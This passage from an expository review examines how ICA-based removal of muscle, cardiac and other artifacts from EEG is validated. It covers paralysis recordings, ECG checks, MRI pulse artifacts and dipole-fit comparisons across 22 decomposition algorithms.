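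The group eventually recorded six people, all staff of its EEG unit or other colleagues. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Each volunteer lay back in a chair inside an electrically shielded cage, with a mask in the throat for artificial ventilation. The team injected 20 mg of cisatracurium, which paralysed the muscles for about an hour, and a second drug to reduce saliva.

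During that hour the volunteers repeated the tasks they had done beforehand. *Quantitating tonic muscle activity in head and neck for artefact removal* (Janani, 2019) lists these tasks, which included resting, learning words, subtracting numbers, listening for rare tones and facing a flashing light. Paralysed people can't open their eyes, so for some tasks a helper held the left eye open with a swab on a stick. Each person contributed about 12 minutes of data from 115 channels.

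These recordings serve two purposes. They are a negative control, because any muscle component that an analyst finds in them is a mistake. They also provide a target, since an ordinary recording should have about the same spectrum as the paralysed one once ICA has removed the muscle activity. (Paralysis silences the eye muscles too, so the target also lacks their spike potentials.)

The recordings with and without paralysis were made at different times, so researchers can compare their average power but not their waveforms. The volunteers' mental state may also have changed. Alpha waves at the back of the head were somewhat stronger during paralysis, possibly because, as Pope and colleagues suggest, people were more alert while they waited for the injection and relaxed afterwards. The chair also supported the head, so the neck muscles probably contributed less than they do in someone sitting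 upright. These limitations could not plausibly explain a 200-fold difference, but they matter when a cleaned recording differs from the target by a few per cent.

### Choosing components by the slope of their spectrum

Fitzgibbon and colleagues, from the same group, used the paralysis recordings to decide which components to delete. Their rule, in *Automatic determination of EMG-contaminated components and validation of independent component analysis* (2016), depends on how steeply a component's power falls as frequency rises. If power P varies with frequency f as

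P = c × f^b

then log P = log c + b log f, so a plot of log power against log frequency is a straight line with slope b. Fitzgibbon and colleagues measured this slope between 7 and 70 Hz. Brain activity has a slope of roughly −1, which means that its power at 70 Hz is about a tenth of its power at 7 Hz. The spectrum of muscle activity is much flatter and may even rise.

The threshold is −0.31, the slope of the flattest component that ICA found in the paralysed recordings. At that slope, power at 70 Hz is still about half the power at 7 Hz (10^−0.31 ≈ 0.49). The rule deletes any component from an ordinary recording that is flatter than this, because it probably contains muscle activity. By construction, the rule deletes nothing from the paralysed recordings of these six people, but someone else's brain might produce a flatter component, and electrical noise can also flatten a spectrum.

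The rule's larger weakness is that it leaves in muscle activity. In an invented example, the brain contributes 100 units of a component's power at 7 Hz and 10 at 70 Hz, while muscle contributes 20 at both. Total power falls from 120 to 30, a slope of about −0.6, so the rule keeps the component even though muscle contributes two thirds of its power at 70 Hz.

Janani found signs that such mixtures are common. With all three ICA algorithms compared, the slopes of the components from ordinary recordings formed one broad group, and most were negative. If ICA had separated brain from muscle cleanly, the slopes would have formed two groups. Fitzgibbon and colleagues considered several stricter thresholds, which would catch more of the mixtures but also delete more brain activity.

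### How much muscle remained

Fitzgibbon and colleagues reported that ICA reduced muscle contamination up to about 50 Hz, and that the automatic rule left about as much contamination as manual selection. Pope and colleagues, from the same group, later estimated a slightly lower limit. They divided the power of each person's ordinary recording by that of the same person's paralysed recording. Uncleaned data began to exceed the paralysed data at about 20 Hz. After ICA, this point rose to about 40 Hz over much of the central scalp, roughly doubling the usable range there. ICA also cleaned the beta band at nearly all sites, but the gamma band remained heavily contaminated.

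The edge of the scalp is much worse. Between 102 and 198 Hz, Janani found that power near the temples was about 300 times that of the paralysed recordings before cleaning and about 30 times afterwards. ICA had removed 90% of the power, but about 97% of what was left was still not brain activity. The result also depended strongly on the number of channels that Janani gave to ICA:

| Channels given to ICA | Power at outer electrodes, relative to paralysis |
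|---|---|
| No cleaning | about 300 times |
| 21 | about 100 times |
| 32 | about 35 times |
| 64 | about 20 times |
| 115 | about 20 times |

This would be expected if there are more muscle sources than ICA components available to separate them. Beyond 64 channels, extra electrodes made little difference at edge sites, although only the full set significantly reduced muscle activity at central sites. Having too few channels can't fully explain the muscle activity that remained.

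A further processing step, the surface Laplacian, removes much of the remaining muscle activity. It estimates the current flowing out through the skull beneath each electrode by comparing that electrode with its neighbours, so it largely suppresses signals that spread widely from distant sources. In the data of Pope and colleagues, the Laplacian alone left central sites almost free of muscle activity up to 100 Hz but failed close to the muscles. *Surface Laplacian of scalp electrical signals and independent component analysis* (2015) combined it with ICA and reported strong suppression at all sites and frequencies, again by comparison with paralysis. The proposed explanation is that ICA removes activity from nearby muscles and the Laplacian suppresses activity from distant ones. If so, much of the muscle activity that ICA leaves at the centre of the scalp comes from muscles further away,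 such as those that hold up the head.

### Whether known brain responses survived

A method could match the paralysed spectrum by removing brain activity along with muscle activity. Fitzgibbon and colleagues therefore included positive controls, which are brain responses that cleaning should preserve. Alpha waves should be stronger when people close their eyes. A rare tone among frequent ones (the oddball task) should evoke a characteristic wave about 300 ms later. A light or sound that pulses at a fixed rate should produce a steady-state response, a peak in the brain's spectrum at that rate. These responses remained after cleaning, and some became stronger or visible for the first time.

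Janani repeated the tests with several algorithms on the six paralysis volunteers, on 13 people who listened to a sound pulsing at 40 Hz, and on 93 healthy people from a larger study. None of the algorithms significantly weakened any response. In the paralysis group, responses to light flashing at 40 and 59 Hz became visible at the back of the head only after cleaning. In the 93 healthy people, cleaning revealed a response at 60 Hz, the refresh rate of the monitor they were watching.

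The alpha and oddball tests are fairly easy to pass. Both responses lie mainly at low frequencies, where muscle activity is weak, and the slope rule rarely deletes a component dominated by low frequencies. With five or six people, a test for differences would also miss a moderate loss. The steady-state responses at 40 Hz and above are more informative because muscle activity dominates that range.

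Even these can't show that the brain signal survived intact. Janani measured each peak by dividing the power at the pulse rate by the power 2 Hz to either side. Suppose a response of 2 units stands on a background of 10, giving a ratio of 12/10 = 1.2. If cleaning halves the response to 1 and cuts the background to 2, the ratio rises to 3/2 = 1.5, so the peak looks clearer even though half the response is gone.

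### Varying brain and muscle activity independently

McMenamin, Shackman and colleagues (2010) tested for both kinds of error in *Validation of ICA-based myogenic artifact correction for scalp and source-localized EEG*. They recorded 17 people while pairing each level of brain activity with each level of muscle activity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a change of brain state raises alpha power from 10 to 40 units and tensing the muscles adds 15.

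| | Relaxed, low alpha | Relaxed, high alpha | Tense, low alpha | Tense, high alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 10 | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| Perfect correction | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Undercorrection | 10 | 40 | 18 | 48 |
| Overcorrection | 6 | 24 | 6 | 24 |

Here, a correction is sensitive if it removes the difference between tense and relaxed muscles, and specific if it preserves the difference between the two brain states. The undercorrected data fail on sensitivity because tensing still adds 8 units. The overcorrected data pass on sensitivity but fail on specificity because the effect of brain state has shrunk from 30 units to 18. An analyst who compared only tense and relaxed recordings would rate the overcorrected data as perfect.

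The team tried several protocols for deciding which components to discard. Some protocols also removed other artifacts, such as those from the eyes. The discarded components together held between one third and three quarters of the variance in the EEG. Strong artifacts can make up most of a recording's variance, so this figure alone isn't enough to tell how much brain activity was lost.

On the scalp, only some of the protocols performed adequately. ICA did better there than regression, which the same laboratory had tested with 17 participants in *Validation of regression-based myogenic correction techniques for scalp and source-localized EEG*. When McMenamin and colleagues used the cleaned EEG to estimate where in the brain the activity arose, ICA-based correction had low validity, probably because ICA had not fully separated muscle activity from brain activity. These source estimates combine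 small voltage differences across the whole scalp, so leftover muscle activity that hardly matters at one electrode can still distort them. Regression didn't protect source estimates either.

### The dispute over the crossed design

The results drew a reply from Olbrich, Jödicke and colleagues (2011), in *ICA-based muscle artefact correction of EEG data*, who thought that the apparent failures might not be ICA's fault. They raised three possibilities:

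- Muscle and brain activity may not be independent over time when a recording contains several conditions.
- The human raters may have misclassified some components.
- The brain itself may behave differently when muscles are tense.

The first point fairly describes what can go wrong, but it hardly defends ICA. Most experiments compare conditions, and muscle tension often differs between them, so a method that needs muscle tension to be unrelated to the condition will have the same trouble in ordinary use.

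Misclassification is a better objection, because it separates the decomposition from the choice of which components to delete. The original results partly support it, since the outcome on the scalp depended on the protocol. But an analyst still has to make that choice, and Hipp and Siegel observed two years later that there was no accepted standard procedure for it.

The last objection is that tensing may itself change brain activity. In the invented example, suppose the effort of tensing lowers the brain's own alpha power from 40 units to 35. A perfect correction would then return 35, but the test would count the missing 5 units as overcorrection. Varying the instructions independently doesn't prevent this error.

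Olbrich and colleagues also contaminated clean EEG artificially, corrected it with ICA, and compared estimates of alpha activity inside the brain. At group level, the contaminated data differed significantly from the clean data, but the corrected data did not. This comparison avoids the problem of a changed brain state, because the clean signal is known. But a non-significant difference at group level doesn't establish that each person's estimates were right. Artificial mixtures may also be too easy to separate. Frølich and Dowding (2018), in *Removal of muscular artifacts in EEG signals*, point out that simulations typically assume muscle activity is independent of the brain signals of interest, which is not always true of real recordings.

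McMenamin and other members of the original team answered the objections in *Electromyogenic Artifacts and Electroencephalographic Inferences Revisited* (2011) and criticized how Olbrich and colleagues had validated ICA. After this exchange, the scalp results are more secure than the source-space results. Both sides agreed that ICA can work on the scalp when analysts choose the right components. For source estimates, a test on artificially contaminated data is not enough to overturn the finding that ICA failed on real muscle tension, even if changes in the brain account for some of that failure.

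### Movements as a test

Frølich and Dowding used a task in which muscle and brain activity change beta power in opposite directions. Eighteen people pressed a brake pedal with the right foot about once a second for five minutes. Beta power over the movement areas of the brain normally falls before and during such a movement. The participants also moved their heads in time with the foot, and the resulting muscle activity raised beta power across the scalp. Electrodes on the leg recorded when each press occurred, which gave the timing of the artifact but not its size, because no electrodes measured the head and neck muscles directly.

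For each person, the team computed

change = (power − reference power) / reference power

and took the highest value within 100 ms of the peak in leg activity. Leftover muscle makes this score positive, and a surviving brain response with little muscle makes it negative. A method that deleted everything related to the movement would score zero. The scores must be percentages, since power can't fall by more than its full amount.

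Without cleaning, the average score was 5.7%. Infomax with ordinary training data brought it to −0.3%, which could mean that both effects had disappeared or that they cancelled out. Training Infomax on data without the frequencies below 14 Hz brought the score to −5.5%. The team filtered only the training data, as Dimigen did in work on eye movements. The filter made more difference than the choice of algorithm. Filtering did not increase the number of components with the scalp map of a single point source, so a count of plausible maps would have missed the improvement.

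A clearly negative score is good evidence that some of the brain response survived. It can't be used to work out how much, because nobody knows the true size of the fall. The score is also relative, so deleting half of the brain's beta power at all times would leave it unchanged. The reference period, 1.2 to 0.8 seconds before each press, must also have overlapped the previous press quite often, which probably makes both effects look smaller. The data stopped at 45 Hz, below much of the range where the paralysis studies found the worst contamination.

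Tou and colleagues studied smearing directly by having 29 people alternate between rest and facial movements. A trained rater judged every component separately on every trial, making 11,025 judgements in all, so a component could count as brain activity on one trial and as muscle on the next. The team used these judgements to construct test recordings with a known clean signal.

Their method, ICA-S^3^M, removes only the muscle part of each component instead of deleting the whole component. It models brain rhythms as damped oscillations and muscle as broadband noise, and estimates from moment to moment how much of the component's variance is muscle. During the movements, it recovered the clean signal at frontal, temporal and occipital sites significantly better than deleting components with an automatic labelling tool did. This directly supports the idea that the components were mixtures,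 because removing only part of each one would have helped little if each had been purely brain or purely muscle.

The team also ran a negative control on a competing method, a neural network trained to clean EEG. The network added an alpha peak to simulated recordings that contained no alpha waves. A user who saw only its output could easily have mistaken the peak for a brain rhythm previously masked by muscle activity. The steady-state responses in the Flinders data also appeared after cleaning, but they are more credible because they occurred at exactly the rate of the light or sound.

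Unlike the paralysis recordings, the facial-movement recordings allow a comparison of waveforms, but their clean signal depends on the rater's judgment. If the rater accepted a component containing some muscle activity as brain activity, that muscle activity became part of the clean signal, and a method that correctly removed it would score worse.

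## Heartbeat components checked against the electrocardiogram

The heart's voltage, unlike that of the head and neck muscles, can be recorded separately with an electrocardiogram (ECG). The ECG electrodes are placed on the chest or limbs, where brain signals are negligible. Each heartbeat produces a tall, narrow spike called the R-peak as activation spreads through the heart's main pumping chambers, then a broader T wave as they recover.

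The ECG gives the precise time of each beat, so components that follow the heartbeat are fairly easy to find. But the brain also responds to every heartbeat, so a component that follows the ECG is not necessarily an artifact.

### Three ways a heartbeat reaches the electrodes

The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp by volume conduction and produces the cardiac field artifact in EEG. *Review of methods to derive the heartbeat-evoked potential* (Virjee, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2026) gives the artifact's amplitude as up to about 10 µV in either direction. The artifact is largest around the R-peak and during the T wave.

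The heart behaves roughly like a current source whose direction turns during each beat, so its scalp map is not strictly fixed. But three fixed maps can describe it, much as a horizontal and a vertical map can describe saccades in every direction:

x(t) = a₁d₁(t) + a₂d₂(t) + a₃d₃(t)

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the strengths of the source along three perpendicular axes, and each a is the scalp map for one axis. The cardiac field therefore suits ICA fairly well, although the maps change somewhat when the heart moves relative to the electrodes, for instance with breathing or a change of posture. The field may also need more than one component. *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG* (Steinfath, Azanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 132 studies of the brain's response to heartbeats, and the studies that gave a number removed one to three cardiac components per person.

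The pulse also produces an artifact, because an electrode over an artery moves slightly each time the vessel expands, adding a slow wave to that channel. Tamburro, Stone and Comani (2019) report in *Automatic Removal of Cardiac Interference (ARCI)* that this wave follows the electrical artifact by about 200 to 300 ms. Its scalp map should be nearly fixed as long as the electrode stays in place, so ICA can isolate it in its own component. Experts found such components in the study's recordings.

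The third effect occurs when researchers record EEG inside a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. A conductor moving in a strong magnetic field develops a voltage. Each heartbeat rotates the head slightly, drives blood (a conducting fluid) through the arteries and expands the scalp. *Identifying the sources of the pulse artefact in EEG recordings* (Mullinger, Havenhand and Bowtell, 2013) reports that the resulting artifact can exceed 200 µV in a 3-tesla scanner.

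Mullinger and colleagues separated these causes in six people lying in a 3-tesla scanner that was not taking images. A bite-bar and a vacuum cushion held the head still. A silicone swimming cap under the electrodes, with conducting gel on top, blocked the voltages produced by blood flow.

| Condition | Reduction in artifact amplitude | Reduction in variation between beats |
|---|---|---|
| Head held still | 61% | 16% |
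| Insulating cap | 42% | 37% |
| Both | 78% | 52% |

Head rotation was therefore the largest source. Mullinger and colleagues also concluded that blood flow contributes more than rotation to the variation between beats, but the evidence for this is weaker because the cap also blocks brain signals, which vary from beat to beat too. In two people recorded outside the scanner, the cap reduced the variation from 9.3 to 0.5 µV.

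ICA is least suited to the in-scanner artifact, because the artifact's sources have different maps and peak at different times. *Heart–Brain Interactions in the MR Environment* (Marino, Liu and colleagues, 2018) identified five successive waves in each beat, and two spatial patterns that together explained 85% of the variance. ICA could handle two fixed maps if their time courses were independent, but the same heartbeat drives both. The artifact also changes from one beat to the next. *Investigating the variability of cardiac pulse artifacts across heartbeats* (Jorge, Bouloc and colleagues, 2019), a study of 12 people at 7 tesla, linked these changes more strongly to breathing and heart rate than to head position.

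### How the ECG check works

The check has four steps:

1. Record the ECG in synchrony with the EEG, find the R-peaks with software and correct any mistakes by eye.
2. Cut each component's time course into segments around the R-peaks, for example from 200 ms before to 600 ms after, and average them.
3. Measure how closely the component follows the ECG, by correlation or phase locking.
4. Mark the components that exceed a threshold, and inspect their time courses and scalp maps.

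Averaging across heartbeats shrinks activity unrelated to the heartbeat by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of beats. Over 400 beats, a 10 µV alpha wave shrinks to about 0.5 µV, while a signal that recurs at the same point in every beat keeps its full size.

Correlation works well for the cardiac field, which reaches the chest and the scalp together, but it can miss the pulse. Suppose the heart beats once per second and the pulse component is a smooth wave that lags the matching wave in the ECG by 250 ms, a quarter of a cycle. The correlation is then cos 90° = 0, although the component follows every beat. Phase locking avoids this problem by measuring whether the lag is constant:

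R = |(1/N) Σ exp(iΔφₙ)|

where Δφₙ is the phase difference between component and ECG at sample n, and N is the number of samples. R is 1 for a constant lag of any length and close to 0 for unrelated signals.

Of the 69 studies in Steinfath and colleagues' review that removed cardiac components with ICA, 37 selected them by hand. Only seven used phase consistency with the ECG to guide the selection, and two used correlation. *Sad faces increase the heartbeat-associated interoceptive information flow within the salience network*, an MEG study, used one of the more thorough procedures, comparing each component with the ECG by time course, power over time and spectrum. It removed an average of 2.23 cardiac components per person, but some of the cardiac field may have remained, according to its discussion of the method.

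Tamburro and colleagues used the ECG to test ARCI, an automatic rule for selecting heartbeat components without an ECG. ARCI selects components whose spectrum peaks at a plausible heart rate and whose waveform repeats from beat to beat. In recordings from 16 people resting with their eyes closed, it selected 23 components. Their spectra had an average correlation of 0.67 with the ECG spectrum, compared with 0.24 for the other components.

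Part of this difference arose because ARCI had chosen the components by their spectra. A power spectrum also contains no timing information, so the comparison can't distinguish the cardiac field from a pulse artifact or from a brain response that recurs at the same rate. Experienced investigators rejected seven of the 23 components. ARCI's overall agreement with them was above 99%, but they had judged only 19 of 2,240 components to be cardiac, so a rule that labeled every component non-cardiac would also have agreed with them about 99% of the time.

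### Heartbeat components inside a scanner

In *Removal of Pulse Artefact from EEG Data Recorded in MR Environment* (2014), Maggioni, Arrubla and colleagues tested several selection rules under especially difficult conditions, inside a 3-tesla MRI scanner. They recorded 63 channels of EEG while twelve people rested with their eyes closed. They first removed most of the pulse artifact by fitting its three main waveforms to each channel and subtracting them, and then used ICA on what was left.

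Each of the four rules for choosing which components to delete used a different measure: the component's share of the variance after each R-peak, its correlation with an average artifact, its tendency to repeat at the interval between heartbeats, or the parts of its frequency content locked to the R-peak. The percentages below are averages over two recordings and two ways of training ICA. The alpha power percentages come from the back of the head in the four people with a clear alpha rhythm.

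| Selection rule | Components deleted, of 63 | Peak-to-peak voltage remaining | Alpha power remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 9 | 72% | 40% |
| Correlation with artifact | 20 | 82% | 71% |
| Repetition at heartbeat interval | 20 | 79% | 61% |
| Frequencies locked to R-peak | 21 | 78% | 59% |

The variance rule deleted the fewest components but removed the most artifact and the most alpha power, so the number of deleted components doesn't reliably indicate how much signal is lost. Some of the missing alpha power was artifact, because the pulse artifact extends into the alpha band. But the variance rule also removed alpha activity that continued steadily between heartbeats, which suggests that it deleted some real brain rhythm. With only four people, the differences in alpha power were not statistically significant. Maggioni and colleagues preferred the rule based on frequencies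 locked to the R-peak. That rule depended on one trained person's inspection of the components.

With the other three rules, cleaning raised power below 8 Hz by 9 to 58% on average across all participants and channels. Deleting a component can raise power when that component was cancelling another one. If two components contribute 10 µV and −8 µV at an electrode, the recording shows 2 µV, and deleting only the first leaves −8 µV. ICA had probably split the artifact across components that partly cancelled each other, and the rules detected only some of them.

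Later papers recommend ICA as a second step. *Automated pipeline for EEG artifact reduction (APPEAR) recorded during fMRI* (Mayeli, Al Zoubi and colleagues, 2021) advises against using it as the main method for this artifact, because its heartbeat components are hard to tell from brain activity. The pipeline first subtracts a template, which is the average of the artifact over neighbouring heartbeats. It then keeps any component whose map lies over the back of the head and whose spectrum is strongest in the alpha band. This protects one known rhythm but not brain activity elsewhere. The review *Artifact Reduction in Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* recommends extra hardware, such as wire loops that record the movement directly, and suggests ICA for any artifact that remains after template subtraction.

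### The brain's own response to the heartbeat

Nerves carry signals about each beat from the heart and arteries to the brain. The cortex's response to these signals, called the heartbeat-evoked potential, appears when researchers average the EEG around the R-peaks. It is small, typically 0.5 to 2 µV according to Steinfath and colleagues and about 1 to 5 µV according to Virjee and colleagues.

In most experiments, neither this response nor the cardiac field causes much trouble, because stimuli arrive at random points in the heartbeat and both average out. Researchers who study the heartbeat-evoked potential have to average around the heartbeat, which preserves the cardiac field along with the response. If a correction leaves a tenth of an 8 µV cardiac field, the remaining 0.8 µV nearly doubles a 1 µV response.

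The ECG check can't separate heart artifacts from the brain's response to the heartbeat, because a component containing only the brain's response would also have a clear average around the R-peak and a high phase-locking value. Timing helps a little, since the brain needs time to respond and a sharp spike exactly at the R-peak must therefore come from the cardiac field. A slow wave 250 ms later could come from the T wave, the pulse or the brain. Even a component with the spike may contain some of the brain's response, because both signals follow the same heartbeat and so violate ICA's assumption of independence.

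The scalp map is also little help in recognizing heartbeat-evoked potentials. There is no agreed map, because published studies have reported them at frontal, central and parietal electrodes.

### Attempts to separate the response from the artifact

Buot, Azzalini and colleagues, in *Does stroke volume influence heartbeat evoked responses?* (2021), recorded MEG in 21 people at rest and measured stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart ejects with each beat, which varies from one beat to the next. The heartbeat-evoked response varied with stroke volume, but only when the team had not corrected for cardiac artifacts. This is good evidence that the uncorrected response contained artifact and that ICA removed much of it. It doesn't show that ICA preserved the brain's response, because the relationship would also have disappeared if ICA had removed both the artifact and the brain's response.

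Virjee and colleagues, who reviewed 207 studies published up to April 2026, conclude that ICA may subtract part of the heartbeat-evoked potential and that no current method perfectly separates this potential from the cardiac field. They also point out that there is no recording in which the true response is known. Published studies rarely allow a comparison of results with and without ICA. Steinfath and colleagues found only one study that had systematically varied a processing step, the choice of reference electrode. Of the 69 studies that removed cardiac components, 49 did not report how many they removed.

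Spinal recordings provide some indirect evidence of overcorrection. *Evaluating cardiac noise correction approaches for non-invasive electrophysiology* (2025) compared ways of removing the heart's signal from recordings made with electrodes over the spinal cord. ICA had the best overall score and made the spinal signal clearer than in the uncleaned data. But signal-space projection, which removes a few fixed spatial patterns, gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio. The suggested explanation is that ICA removed too many components and took some of the spinal signal with them.

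Some researchers test the final result instead of the components. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* (2025) addressed a slow brain wave that builds up before an expected stimulus and can be mistaken for a change in the heartbeat-evoked potential. One control repeats the analysis 100 times with false heartbeat times. An effect that is just as strong around false heartbeats can't be a response to real ones. This negative control is useful for task-related activity, but it can't rule out the cardiac field, which disappears with false heartbeat times just as a real brain response to the heartbeat would.

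*Neural and Cardiac Contributions to Perceptual Suppression During Cycling* (2025) checked for the cardiac field by applying the same statistical tests to the ECG as to the heartbeat-evoked potential. If the ECG differs between two conditions in the same way as the EEG, the cardiac field may explain the EEG difference. Steinfath and colleagues found that 45% of the studies they reviewed had used the ECG in a control of this kind. They caution that a single pair of ECG electrodes may not capture the whole three-dimensional field, and that the result can depend on their placement.

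Another option is to analyse only the part of the heartbeat in which the cardiac field is weakest. Several studies use the window from 455 to 595 ms after the R-peak because earlier measurements found very little of the heart's field there. This window could also be used to test ICA, much as Dimigen's still-eye intervals were for eye components. If deleting a cardiac component changed the average EEG in this window, the component would probably contain something besides the cardiac field. That could still be the pulse, whose influence on heartbeat-evoked responses Steinfath and colleagues consider unclear.

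## Cortical components checked by fitting a dipole

Researchers usually check cortical components by their scalp maps, because no instrument outside the head can record a single patch of cortex the way an electrocardiogram records the heart. They calculate how closely the map matches one that a single small source of current inside the head would produce, and take a close match as a sign that the component comes from one place.

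Many components pass this test, and algorithms that make their components more independent generally produce more that pass. But a good fit alone is weak evidence, because components from a preparatory step that only removes correlations pass far more often than ICA components do.

### Why a patch of cortex looks like a dipole

A current dipole is a source from which current flows out at one point and back in at another point very close by. An active pyramidal cell behaves roughly like this. The strength and direction of the current form a vector called the dipole moment, and the moments of parallel neighbouring cells add up. If N cells are active in synchrony, their total moment is N times that of one cell, but if they are active independently, it is typically only √N times as large. A million synchronous cells therefore produce a total moment about a thousand times that of a million independent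 ones.

*Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) argues that the synchronous patches should be compact. Connections between cortical neurons are much denser within a tenth of a millimetre than over longer distances, and connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, mostly run straight in and out. Synchrony should therefore arise mainly among neighbouring neurons.

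A small patch of cortex produces nearly the same scalp map as a single equivalent dipole near the patch's centre, typically slightly beneath it. The patch's exact shape has little effect because, in a uniform conductor, the voltage of a dipole falls with the square of the distance, while the finer details of the field fall at least with the cube.

The map also depends on the direction of the dipole. The dipole of a patch on the crown of a fold (a gyrus) points towards the scalp, so its map has one peak directly above the patch. The dipole of a patch on the wall of a groove (a sulcus) points sideways, so its map has a positive peak on one side and a negative peak on the other.

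### Fitting a dipole to a scalp map

A forward head model predicts the voltage at every electrode from a dipole's position and moment. It needs the shapes of the tissues, their conductivities and the positions of the electrodes. Delorme and colleagues used four nested spheres, the largest with a radius of 85 mm, and a skull that conducted about 80 times less well than the brain. Fitting software searches for the position and moment whose predicted map comes closest to that of the component. It then computes the residual variance:

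RV = Σ(mᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σmᵢ²

where mᵢ is the component's weight at electrode i and pᵢ is the dipole's prediction.

In an invented example with four electrodes, the component's weights are 10, 0, 0 and −10, and the best dipole predicts 9, 3, −4 and −8. The differences are 1, −3, 4 and −2, and their squares add up to 30. The squares of the weights add up to 200, so the residual variance is 30/200 = 15%. Researchers commonly set the limit at 5%, 10% or 15%, so this component would only just meet the loosest limit. A real fit needs many more electrodes, because a dipole has six adjustable numbers and could match four weights almost perfectly. Doubling all the weights would double the best prediction and leave the residual variance unchanged, so it doesn't matter that ICA can't determine a component's scale.

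A near-dipolar map is useful evidence because ICA receives no electrode positions, head shapes or conductivities. Shuffling the channels before running ICA would produce the same components, with their weights shuffled in the same way.

However, a dipole fit checks only a component's map, and a component with the right map can still have the wrong time course. In the two-electrode example, the fit would not detect the second error, in which the blink's map was right but its time course contained alpha activity.

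### Twenty-two algorithms on the same recordings

Delorme and colleagues compared 22 ways of decomposing the same EEG recordings: 20 ICA and related algorithms, PCA, and sphering, a form of whitening. The team recorded 71 channels from 14 people as they memorized letters, with about 300,000 time points per person. They dropped one recording in which no algorithm substantially reduced the dependence between signals. Each method returned 71 components for each of the remaining 13 recordings.

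For every method, the team measured the share of near-dipolar components and the mutual information reduction (MIR), which is the amount of shared information that the unmixing removes:

MIR = [h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)] − [h(y₁) + … + h(yₙ)] + log|det W|

Here h is the entropy of a single signal, the x's are channels, the y's are components and W is the unmixing matrix. Mutual information depends on the joint entropy of all 71 signals, which is not feasible to compute. The joint entropy of the data cancels out in the difference in mutual information between channels and components. The remaining entropies each involve one signal and are easy to estimate from a histogram.

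| Method | MIR (kilobits per second) | Components below 10% residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| AMICA | 43.12 | 48.6% |
| Infomax | 43.07 | 41.6% |
| Extended Infomax | 43.02 | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 42.71 | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 42.51 | 24.5% |
| Sphering | 42.34 | 87.0% |
| PCA | 41.86 | 4.4% |

AMICA did best among the ICA algorithms on both measures. It learns the distribution of each component's values from the data, whereas Infomax assumes one fixed shape for all components and extended Infomax chooses between two. SOBI instead removes correlations between time-shifted copies of the signals. PCA did badly because most of its maps, which must be orthogonal, look like checkerboards.

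Delorme and colleagues then plotted MIR and dipolarity against each other for 18 of the methods, using a stricter limit of 5% residual variance. A straight line accounted for 96% of the variation between methods (R² = 0.96). This is surprising because MIR depends only on the signals' time courses and dipolarity only on the components' maps, and the team knew of no simple mathematical reason for a link. A physical explanation is that the EEG comes largely from compact sources that act almost independently. An algorithm that gets closer to independence would then recover more of those sources, along with their dipolar maps.

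The relation was weaker within single recordings. The average R² was 0.64, and the slope was positive in 12 of the 13 recordings. Averaging over recordings had evidently removed much of the scatter. The 18 methods also don't provide independent evidence, since many are closely related and all processed the same data.

The percentages may not hold for other recordings. The team chose the 14 people from a group of 23 based on the quality of their ICA decompositions. They judged seven decompositions to be better, meaning that relatively many maps looked dipolar, and seven to be poorer. This selection affects the expected number of near-dipolar components more than it affects the comparison between algorithms.

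### Why sphering passes the test

Sphering is the whitening step described in the first section. Because it ends by rotating the data back to the original axes, each component remains tied to one electrode. The component's map peaks at that electrode and fades around it, much like the map of a dipole directly beneath the electrode and pointing at the scalp. As a result, 87% of the sphering components were near-dipolar, although nobody believes the brain has one source under each electrode. Most of the cortex lies in sulci, where dipoles often point sideways. Sphering reproduced the maps of sideways dipoles poorly, as the team saw with components for sideways eye movements and a forehead muscle.

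Most of the ICA algorithms in the comparison begin by sphering the data, so they start with mostly near-dipolar maps and lose many of them as they make the components more independent. An algorithm that stopped too early could therefore score higher on dipolarity than one that had finished. The number of near-dipolar components alone isn't enough to judge how well a method has separated the sources.

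With sphering, a plausible map can also come with the wrong time course. Delorme and colleagues picked seven recognizable AMICA components, such as blinks and alpha waves, and looked for the sphering components with the most similar maps. Several maps matched well, but their time courses did not, so the researchers left sphering out of the fitted line.

They left out three other algorithms, SONS, eeA and ERICA, because these removed less mutual information than sphering. The algorithms' default settings may not have suited recordings with so many channels. The exclusions are reasonable, but the result depends heavily on them. With the published averages at the 10% limit, R² is about 0.93 for the 18 methods, 0.26 with sphering added and 0.01 for all 22. ERICA removed the least mutual information of all, 38.78 kilobits per second, yet 39.7% of its components were near-dipolar, almost as many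 as for Infomax.

The relation between independence and the number of near-dipolar maps therefore holds among methods that separate the data reasonably well, but not in general. It still provides evidence that a count of dipolar maps alone can't. If near-dipolar maps were only left over from sphering, the algorithms that made the components most independent would have no obvious reason to produce the most of them. Compact, nearly independent sources would explain why they do.

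Those sources may lie outside the brain. The counts include every component, and eye movements, scalp muscles and single noisy electrodes can also produce near-dipolar maps. Near-dipolar components appear even in recordings in which researchers have blocked all brain signals. An analyst has to use the dipole's position and the component's spectrum and time course to decide whether the source is cortical.

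Some researchers still use the number of components that a dipole fits well as a measure of quality. *Characterizing and Removing Artifacts Using Dual-Layer EEG during Table Tennis* compared cleaning procedures partly by how many components had a residual variance below 15%. It also counted the components that an automatic tool labelled as brain activity, which makes the comparison more informative.

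### Replications and a critical simulation

Later studies reproduced the relation on the same recordings. Frank, Makeig and Delorme (2022), in *A Framework to Evaluate Independent Component Analysis applied to EEG signal*, added two versions of the Picard algorithm and found an R² of 0.97. Picard gave results close to Infomax's, as expected, because it solves the same problem with a faster search. Huberty and O'Reilly (2026), in *AMICA-Python*, reran the analysis with their new version of AMICA. R² was 0.964 for the original algorithms and 0.962 with the new versions included. At the 5% limit, 29.1% of the new program's components were near-dipolar, compared with 30.0% for the original program.

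These studies show that the calculation is reproducible, but they add no new people, tasks or recording equipment. Most of the algorithms they add are closely related to ones already on the line.

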